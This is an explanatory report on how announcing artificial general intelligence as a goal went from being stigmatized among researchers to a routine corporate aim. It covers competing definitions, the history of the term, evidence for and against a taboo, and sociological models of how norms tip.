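# How openly pursuing artificial general intelligence became a normal corporate goal

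## What AGI is and what changed between 2000 and 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. The aim is about as old as AI research, which began in the 1950s, but the term and the practice of companies announcing AGI as their goal are newer. In the early 2000s, AGI was the project of a small group of researchers at the edge of the field. By February 2026, Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) listed OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta among the companies that state it as a goal.

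A few episodes show how much more openly AI leaders came to talk about AGI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he was co-editing a book on human-level AI with the working title "Real AI", but dropped the title as too controversial. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a founder of the company DeepMind, began telling a conference in San Francisco what he hoped to build but stalled before saying "AGI", according to a magazine profile republished by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Five days later Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that the head of the largest AI chipmaker had said AGI was already here. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026)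 that neither man offered a definition or a test.

Narrow AI is a system designed for one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. This definition offers something to measure and doesn't depend on how the system works inside. But Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and that legal or ethical reasons may prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial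 Intelligence*, add that choosing economic value as the measure is a value judgement, since it treats other kinds of work as worth less. OpenAI has also used a different definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or work.

Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, described AGI as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, in a post quoted in Gary Marcus's *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, regards this as a subtle redefinition that shifts the standard the two men had set in a public discussion a year earlier. Legg has also described a scale of AI capability. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*,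 it runs from minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks most people perform, through full AGI, which covers everything human minds have managed, including new scientific theories and symphonies, to superintelligence. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that.

The third definition comes from a contract. Microsoft had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a more concrete test than the Charter's. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported this in December 2024, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes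 the passage. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the contract also required systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, a condition many retellings omit. A highly profitable but narrow program would therefore not have qualified. OpenAI did not at that time expect to turn an annual profit until 2029, so the profit threshold was a long way off.

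Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. This criticism fits the contract very well, because the contract's definition decided who owned what. It fits Legg's wording less well. Marcus is right that a less demanding definition brings the date of success nearer, but no one's rights depend on Legg's wording.

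### Generality and level of ability

Much of the confusion over these definitions comes from treating AGI as a point on a single scale, when how many kinds of task a system can handle is separate from how well it handles them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word), which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean something he would call superintelligence.

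Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, built a classification on the two dimensions. They compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. To earn a rating, a general system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at some. The table gives their levels, some of their examples, and where they place the definitions above.

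| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Roughly Legg's definition of AGI |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | Roughly the OpenAI Charter's definition |
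| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | Superintelligence |

A system that performed at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on nearly all desk work, such as drafting contracts, keeping accounts, translating and writing code, would pass Legg's test. It would fail OpenAI's test as Morris and colleagues read the Charter, because four in ten skilled workers would still do the job better. It would pass on a looser reading that requires only beating the average worker, and the Charter does not settle which reading is meant. Whether the system would meet the $100 billion condition depends on facts outside the system. If five rival firms sold equally good systems, competition would push the price towards cost, and perhaps none of them could ever earn that much.

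Some researchers would drop the second dimension. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because the term is about generality. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can attempt mathematics but does not reliably get it right does not yet qualify as AGI. Because the disagreement is about what the term means, no benchmark result could settle it.

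Better measurement would still help. One attempt, *A Definition of AGI*, sets the threshold at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and breaks that down using a standard psychological model of human abilities. But no test is generally accepted, and results can depend heavily on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. In figures the AGI Society collected, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it through the testers' standard software and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The testers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

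### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper discussed how molecular manufacturing and AGI would affect the balance of power. Gubrud feared that rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to arm first and to strike first. He defined the term, which few people noticed, as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that can stand in for human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation.

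Legg reinvented the term about five years later. Goertzel and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, needed to replace the book title "Real AI". Goertzel thought it too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for ideas by email, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", partly because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether programs have minds. The new term also recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel did not love the term, but accepted it as the best option available. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's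 *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007.

The term "artificial general intelligence" began as a compromise meant to give less offence, but it still offended some people. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to recover the field's original goal when projects like Deep Blue had drawn attention to single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative. She saw it as dividing researchers into those with a serious aim and those supposedly wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work, such as research on games, later helped advance machine intelligence. Both accounts can be true, because a term that rallies a minority will tend to irritate the majority it leaves out.

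### The companies and the dates

This report refers often to seven organizations. Google DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 as DeepMind, belongs to Google. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. Microsoft, the software company, has been OpenAI's partner and investor since 2019. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and whose chief executive is Mark Zuckerberg, trains its own models. Amazon, which sells goods and cloud computing, has invested in Anthropic. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon said in 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models.

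- 1997: Gubrud uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence".
- About 2002: Legg proposes it to Goertzel as a book title.
- August 2010: Hassabis speaks in San Francisco about ways of building AGI.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, which includes a promise to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI".
- July 2019: Microsoft invests in OpenAI, which intends to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison quotes the announcement).
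- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2024: Zuckerberg commits Meta to AGI, while admitting to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.
- January 2025: Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investor SoftBank, says at a press conference of President Trump's that AGI is coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence comes after it; Hanna and Bender quote the remarks.
- April 2026: Microsoft and OpenAI remove AGI as a trigger from their contract.
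- September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman and Huang say that AGI is here.

### Saying, working and believing

A company openly pursues AGI when its chief executive or an official document says publicly that its own research aims at AGI or superintelligence. The Charter clearly qualifies, as does DeepMind's official account of its long-term aim in 2022, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, which was to solve intelligence by developing general problem-solving systems "known as artificial general intelligence". Zuckerberg's announcement also qualifies, even though it gave no definition. Huang's statement does not, because the Nvidia chief executive was talking about another company's model. Legg's forecast does not qualify either, because it concerns when AGI will arrive rather than what a company intends.

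The concept covers only what a company says. A company's statements, its work and the beliefs of its people can each change independently.

Goertzel's book got a new title but kept its subject. OpenAI has also changed its wording more than once. In April 2026 it published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than its Charter had, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported. *Our principles* still refers to "other AGI efforts", as if such projects were familiar and OpenAI were one of them. Less than five months later, Brockman was announcing the AGI era. These changes in wording don't necessarily mean that the research changed direction twice.

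A company can work toward AGI without using the term. Anthropic's mission statement, as Morris and colleagues quote it, is to "ensure transformative AI helps people and society". It does not mention AGI, yet the company trains general-purpose models much as OpenAI does, so a count of firms that use the term would miss it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* lists among the October 2025 contract terms a cap on computing power that would apply if Microsoft built AGI with OpenAI's technology before an official declaration. The parties evidently thought Microsoft might do such work, regardless of what it was telling the public about its aims.

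Belief is the hardest of the three to observe, since most of the evidence for it is what people say. A researcher in 2002 had reason to understate an ambition that colleagues might laugh at, while an executive raising money in 2026 has reason to overstate confidence. Contracts are somewhat better evidence, because the parties stand to lose if they get the terms wrong. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a profit threshold in 2023 and added an independent panel of experts in October 2025 to check any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's remaining payments "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. These terms suggest that neither side thought AGI impossible, but they don't show that either side expected it, since careful lawyers also provide for events that their clients consider unlikely.

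## Whether pursuing AGI was ever taboo

A taboo is a norm so strong that people are penalized for even proposing or discussing an act. Several people who built today's AI companies remember AGI as something close to a taboo, but other attitudes could have produced much the same silence. One is disbelief, the view that nobody can build AGI, or not within any period worth planning for. Another is low priority, the view that AGI may be possible but other problems should come first. A third is stigma, which discredits people for what they do or whom they associate with.

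Suppose a doctoral student in 2003 proposed a thesis on human-level AI. An adviser who replied that nobody knew how to begin would be expressing disbelief. One who suggested getting computer vision to work first would be treating the goal as a low priority. One who warned that hiring committees would think the student was a crank would be describing a stigma. If the goal were taboo, proposing it would itself count against the student, even if the student promised no quick results and the adviser privately thought the idea sound.

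| Attitude | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Disbelief | Technical objections; the same doubts in private as in public; hostility that fades when results improve |
| Low priority | Money and students moving to other problems while people still discuss the long-term goal freely |
| Stigma | Ridicule, euphemism, and researchers keeping their distance from certain people or labels |
| Taboo | Penalties for raising the subject at all, even for people who make no forecasts; self-censorship by people who privately favour the goal |

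Penalties are the most useful evidence of a taboo. Secrecy is weaker evidence, because people hide an aim to avoid ridicule as readily as to avoid punishment. It also matters whether people were penalized for pursuing AGI or for promising it. Scientists in most fields disapprove of colleagues who announce results they can't deliver, so many AGI enthusiasts would have met disapproval even if pursuing AGI was acceptable.

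### The founders' ambition and what it came to cost

The founders of AI research spoke openly about building machines with general intelligence. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it (Dr. Dobb's reprints the opening). They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Herbert Simon, another founder, said in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

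Muehlhauser (2016) traced these forecasts to their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found that later writers had exaggerated some of them. In 1970, for example, Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Optimism was still common. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 percent expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and another 32 percent within 50. The ambition did not visibly harm the founders' careers. McCarthy, Minsky and Simon each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

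By the mid-1970s, most AI researchers had realized how hard human-level AI would be to build, and few experts still discussed it as a possibility for the next few decades. Muehlhauser knows of no further expert survey on the question until 2005. A taboo could explain the 33-year gap, but so could a loss of interest in a question that no longer seemed urgent.

The nearest thing to an official penalty came in Britain. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI to the Science Research Council, which funded British research. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, explains in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill endorsed practical work on industrial automation and computer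 work that helped to explain the brain, but he opposed uniting them in a new science of machine intelligence. He therefore opposed the general ambition, but his arguments were about what deserved public money, and nothing in the report made the subject taboo.

The American cuts of the same period had less to do with AGI. Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) from funding work without a direct military use because it was worried during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities. Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an "AI winter", a period of collapsing money and interest. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, even as the field's most general aim receded.

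The aim receded further in the 1980s, when companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosing blood infections. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that some people already called the "AI Winter". Companies would fail, money would dry up, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. McDermott thought this unlikely. Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried instead that the hard problems were becoming a low priority, with fewer and fewer people working on them because building products was easier and paid better.

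The AI winter arrived within a few years. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that DARPA abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and the market for expert systems collapsed. By 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language texts less than a third as often as at its peak. No Turing Award went to AI research from 1995 to 2010.

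A collapse like this could plausibly create a stigma against grand aims. A funder who has lost money on one laboratory's promises may distrust others, so researchers have a reason to disapprove of colleagues who state grand aims, even if they share them. But the winter discredited AI as a whole, including its narrowest applications, and some very general projects survived it. Cyc, which began in the 1980s with money from an industrial consortium, aimed to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It moved to a private company in 1994 and is still running.

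### What the pioneers remember

The best-known accounts of the years that followed come from four people. Legg told MIT Technology Review around 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that even in 2010, when he and his partners started DeepMind, they met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". The magazine also paraphrased Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AGI used to be a dirty word, and Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, as saying that he thought the idea was loony. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who even raised the idea of a machine that truly thinks was taken for a "nutcase".

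"Lunatic", "loony" and "nutcase" are judgements of a person's sanity. They are consistent with people disbelieving in AGI and stigmatizing those who did believe in it. Only Sutskever's "dirty word" implies that the term itself gave offence. None of the four mentions a lost job, a refused grant or a rejected paper. Ng's remark supports what the other three say about how they were seen, and it deserves extra weight because he is recalling his own scorn and has no obvious reason to invent it.

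All four were looking back, and Legg, Sutskever and Goertzel had seen their unpopular idea become a major industry. A founder who turned out to be right has a better story if people scorned the idea at first, so some exaggeration is likely. The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because the best witnesses to a taboo would be researchers who dropped the subject to protect their careers, and reporters seldom interview people about work they didn't do.

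Two episodes from the period look like self-censorship, though neither involved giving up the subject. Goertzel and Pennachin dropped their book's first title, "Real AI", partly out of worry that it insulted everybody else's work, and Hassabis hesitated over the term "AGI" in San Francisco in 2010.

### What people wrote at the time

The most famous report from the time is about the term "artificial intelligence" rather than AGI. In October 2005, John Markoff of The New York Times wrote that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term because they feared looking like wild-eyed dreamers. Later retellings narrowed the claim. *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019), a web page that copies text from Wikipedia, describes researchers avoiding any mention of "human level" AI for fear of the same label. Markoff's version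 is good evidence of stigma, but the stigma applied to people who built spam filters as well as people who hoped to build thinking machines. He was also describing a period that had already passed.

Some of the renaming also had reasons other than embarrassment. Haigh notes that promoters sold "expert systems" as a less controversial brand than AI, which does suggest embarrassment. But neural network researchers called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" because "AI" had come to mean a rival approach based on symbols and logic, so they had a reason to avoid the term whatever its reputation.

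Markoff was writing just after Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford, had won a desert race. A blog post from that month, *behind artificial intelligence* (2005), quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec. He said many informed observers had concluded from decades of disappointing experiments that the problems would remain unsolved for many more decades, "but now everyone knows differently". Moravec was describing disbelief, which a single impressive result had weakened.

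In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher who had worked in AI since the 1960s, published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" in AI Magazine, the journal of the field's main American association. The title suggests he expected readers to laugh at the idea. The article proposed an "employment test", also described in his history of the field (Nilsson, 2010), which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in similar terms. Nilsson had been making the case for a decade. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995), also in AI Magazine, described how the field had moved from general problem-solvers to specialized programs, and predicted a return. In April 2008 he taught the subject to Stanford students under the title *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. If there was a taboo, it did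 not stop Nilsson from writing about human-level AI in the field's own magazine or teaching it at a leading university.

Nilsson was not alone. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, wrote in 2003 that computational intelligence was "the manifest destiny of computer science". According to *A.I. Gone Awry*, an article in Skeptic magazine by the computer scientist Kassan, newspapers including The New York Times and the San Francisco Chronicle announced in March 2005 that Jeff Hawkins's new company would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. Kassan himself argued at length that the quest was futile. At the 2009 conference on AGI, Laird, Wray and colleagues, some of them professors at the University of Michigan and Arizona State University, presented a paper on how to evaluate human-level systems.

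Public funding is harder to interpret. In the 2000s, DARPA's PAL programme funded software assistants that would reason, learn from experience, explain their actions and handle unexpected situations. Its largest project, CALO, involved more than thirty universities and companies. DARPA presented the programme as a way to help military decision-makers, not as a step towards AGI. Researchers could evidently get funding for work on very broad abilities by tying it to a practical task, which suggests that DARPA cared more about the stated purpose than about their long-term hopes.

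But Nilsson himself complained that concern for respectability had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He had heard colleagues say that since the field had at last made solid progress, it shouldn't risk its good name. He thought this led to too much work on tools that help people think and too little on machines that think for themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted these remarks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Santilli reproduces them. Bostrom added that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston, all senior figures, had made similar complaints.

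This is the best evidence of a norm, because it concerns what researchers thought they ought to do, not only what they thought possible. It also helps explain why the embarrassment could outlast the AI winter, since a field that has just recovered its reputation has more to lose from one researcher's wild promises than a field nobody respects. But the people who complained about this embarrassment were secure enough to say whatever they liked, so their freedom is weak evidence of whether a postdoctoral researcher looking for a permanent job could speak as openly.

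Others had reasons that had little to do with respectability. In MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence*, from December 2009, the psychologist Steven Pinker blamed the fading of theoretical AI on a focus, since the 1980s, on getting software to market. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of a research institute in Florida, rejected human-level AI as a goal altogether. According to Nilsson, they pointed out that aircraft fly without imitating birds, that programs already beat people at many tasks, and that "human cognition is not in short supply". They objected openly that the goal was misconceived, a position that fits none of the four attitudes in the table. Nilsson answered that employers would always want cheaper labour and scientists would always want to understand the brain.

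### Brooks and Ng as hard cases

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT, rejects the idea that AI researchers ever abandoned the goal. In *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018), he wrote that thousands of them had been working towards human-level intelligence for 62 years. They studied toy worlds of wooden blocks because they could make progress there, and they hoped the answers would matter for general intelligence. On this account, researchers could write narrow papers while still pursuing general intelligence, and they said little about AGI mostly because they were working on more tractable problems first.

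Brooks overstates when he says that *all* AI researchers ultimately wanted general intelligence, since Hayes and Ford plainly did not. But he is scathing about the people who used the term "AGI". He counted 47 papers in ten years of their journal and found none about a working system that displayed intelligence in any meaningful way. He also warned journalists against outsiders without academic posts who tell stories about how different they are. Brooks considered the aim honourable but thought the group that had named itself after it deserved little attention. A stigma on people can work in exactly this way, although Brooks bases his judgement on a count of results that anyone could check.

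Ng's position is harder to classify. He told a reporter that AGI was loony, but he also wrote in his newsletter, in a letter headed *Artificial general intelligence*, that he had always thought building it was one of the grandest challenges of our time. Nearly 17 years before the letter, probably in the mid-2000s, he had helped organize a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The conference gave the workshop a room even though, as he recalls, the topic was controversial and very few deep-learning researchers were interested in it.

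The two statements are compatible if Ng found the confidence of AGI's promoters loony, rather than the research question. His letter supports this reading. Ng blames hype, some of it from entrepreneurs promoting their companies, for making "many respectable scientists shy away from talking about it". He compares AGI with cold fusion, the long-discredited hope of cheap nuclear energy at low temperatures, which even responsible scientists for a time risked their reputations by discussing. If discussing AGI carried a similar risk, "taboo" is close to accurate.

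Ng dates the worst of the hype to about a decade before the letter, roughly the early 2010s, when the AI winter was ending and DeepMind already existed. So the embarrassment came from new promoters as well as from promises made in the 1960s. By Ng's account, the people who talked most loudly about AGI made it harder for cautious colleagues to talk about it at all.

### Where each word fits

From 1955 to the early 1970s, none of the four attitudes was typical of AI researchers, though the field had outside critics throughout. From about 1973 to the late 1980s, attitudes changed mostly because researchers doubted that success would come quickly and were drawn to practical applications. Michie's laboratory lost funding because of its ambitions, but most American researchers who moved to expert systems did so because the work offered funding, customers and problems they could solve.

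"Stigma" best describes the period from the late 1980s to the early 2010s. At first it affected anyone who used the term "AI". As AI regained its standing in the 2000s, the stigma narrowed to people who announced general intelligence as their immediate project, above all those outside universities or early in their careers, such as Goertzel and Legg. Nilsson, Minsky and Feigenbaum, who were not in that group, could publish much the same views without apparent harm. The stigma arose because people thought the task was hopeless for the time being, and so thought the enthusiasts foolish. Legg told MIT Technology Review that by 2020 some people were still uncomfortable with AGI but it was "coming in from the cold".

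To show that there was a taboo in the strict sense, we would need evidence that researchers suffered for raising the question modestly. Neither the pioneers' stories nor the writing of the time contains such a case, though junior researchers in particular departments may have faced a taboo. Superintelligence is a better candidate. Nilsson noted in his history that the idea of a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of progress driven by machines smarter than people, had met "much derision", but he discussed human-level AI in the same chapter as a respectable goal. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that she had thought superintelligence was something "you definitely shouldn't mention" if you wanted people to take you seriously in public. Grace studies AI's future and its risks, so her caution may partly reflect a separate stigma on warning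 about AI. But she was describing a rule about speech, which she believed had held until chief executives began to break it.

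## How norms tip and how taboos decay

Behaviour can change completely while opinions barely move, because many people decide what to do partly by watching how many others are already doing it. So when a rule about what people may say breaks down, most people may not have changed their minds, though observers often conclude that they have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) modelled such cases mathematically, and later writers on norm change have built on it.

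### Thresholds

Granovetter, a sociologist, considered choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each one. His running example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A person's threshold is the number (or share) of others who must join before that person thinks the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks, and so joins too. Someone with a threshold of 0 will break a window alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 waits until 80 others are rioting.

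Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

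In general, let F(x) be the share of the group with thresholds of x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step t. At the next step, everyone with a threshold of r(t) or lower has joined, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when it reaches a share r where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(0) is 1 percent, F(1 percent) is 2 percent, and the share keeps rising to 100 percent. In the altered crowd, F(1 percent) is still 1 percent, so the riot stops at 1 percent.

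Granovetter found similar jumps when he replaced the artificial, evenly spaced thresholds with a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25, so the average person was no more inclined to riot, and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increased to about six. Just past that point, it jumped to nearly 100. Granovetter admitted that he saw no obvious sociological explanation for such an abrupt change.

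Luck also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose that a city's residents have evenly spaced thresholds, from 0 to 99 percent, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14 percent will contain exactly one person willing to start but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent, who would join next. More than half the crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that perfectly represented the city.

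Whom people watch also matters. A person with a threshold of 50 percent stays out of a riot if 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined and all are strangers. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and each friend counts double, the perceived share of rioters is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. In a small profession where everyone knows the leading figures, a few announcements could therefore have much more influence than their number suggests.

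### Opinions that people hide

Granovetter took people's preferences as given. Someone may have a high threshold because they dislike the act, or because they would like to do it but fear what others would think. The economist Timur Kuran called the fearful person's behaviour preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure.

*Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, drew on Kuran to explain why arrangements that look secure can collapse quickly. Public criticism of apartheid inside South Africa greatly understated private opposition, and people under communist governments also hid their views. Because outsiders and neighbours could see only what people said in public, almost everyone underestimated how many wanted change. Kuran wrote that people can abruptly abandon a norm when those who helped sustain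 it "suddenly discover a common desire for change".

According to Sunstein, people weigh three things when they choose: how much they value the option itself, how it will affect their reputation, and how it will affect their opinion of themselves. A change in norms can alter the last two without changing the first, so a researcher might begin to announce an aim he or she had held for twenty years.

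People who dislike a norm still have a reason to wait for someone else to challenge it, because everyone who shares their view gains if the norm changes, but the first challenger suffers the most. Sunstein called people who set out to change norms "norm entrepreneurs". They can overcome this problem by signalling their own commitment, building coalitions and making defiance easier for others. If they succeed, a "norm bandwagon" follows, in which each defector makes defecting easier for the next, until people who keep to the old norm are the ones who meet disapproval. Sunstein called a rapid shift towards new norms a "norm cascade".

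Hidden views are only one possible source of a cascade. In *Growing outrage*, Sunstein (2018) contrasts two episodes from his own career. In the late 1980s he saw an older professor stroking a student's hair. The student told him it was no problem, but half an hour later she came to his office in tears and said it happened all the time. A change of norms would have freed her to say what she already felt. In 2015 students at Harvard Law School protested against the school's seal, which came from a slave-owning family. Hardly anyone had objected to the seal before 2014, so the protest created a new view instead of revealing one that many people had been hiding. In intermediate cases, people feel a vague discomfort that becomes a definite opinion only once others voice it. These three kinds of case are hard to tell apart from outside.

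People also copy one another when they have no fear of disapproval. In an information cascade, they treat other people's choices as evidence about the facts. If A and B both seem alarmed about genetically modified food, C may decide that there is cause for alarm, and D will then need considerable confidence to disagree with all three. If D agrees, the agreement is sincere, but all four people may be relying on the independent judgement of only one or two. Sunstein notes that people who join late tend to overestimate how much independent judgement the agreement reflects.

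### The life cycle of a norm

Thresholds and hidden opinions explain how a change can spread, but not who starts it or what happens afterwards. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a well-known paper from the study of international politics, covers the whole process. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divides a norm's life into emergence, cascade and internalization, with a tipping point between the first two.

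| Stage | Main actors | Motives | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and the organizations they work through | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have adopted the norm, international organizations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Praise, ridicule, pressure and imitation |
| Internalization | Professions and officials | Habit; people no longer weigh the choice | Training and repetition |

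Emergence depends heavily on individuals. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which persuaded governments to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs like Dunant must compete with norms that people already hold, so they choose their language carefully. Sometimes they deliberately break the rules of good conduct, as British suffragettes did when they smashed windows and went on hunger strike. Finnemore and Sikkink find it difficult to explain such people without altruism or conviction, although they add that many act on a new understanding of their interests rather than against them. Their account was not designed for entrepreneurs who expect to make money from the new norm.

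During the cascade, governments adopt the norm because they want other governments to regard them as legitimate, partly because their own citizens pay attention to that judgment. They also want to show that they belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink consider "contagion" too passive a word for this, because the states and campaigners that already support the norm actively press the rest.

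Once a norm is fully internalized, people stop arguing about it. Few now debate whether women should vote, for example. Much of this internalization happens through professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and economists to value certain things above others. Many norms never get this far. Temperance never reached a tipping point, though many of its campaigners also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage.

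Finnemore and Sikkink draw their evidence of tipping mainly from women's suffrage and land mines. Twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. By May 1997, 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and 124 states backed the Ottawa treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink infer that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them.

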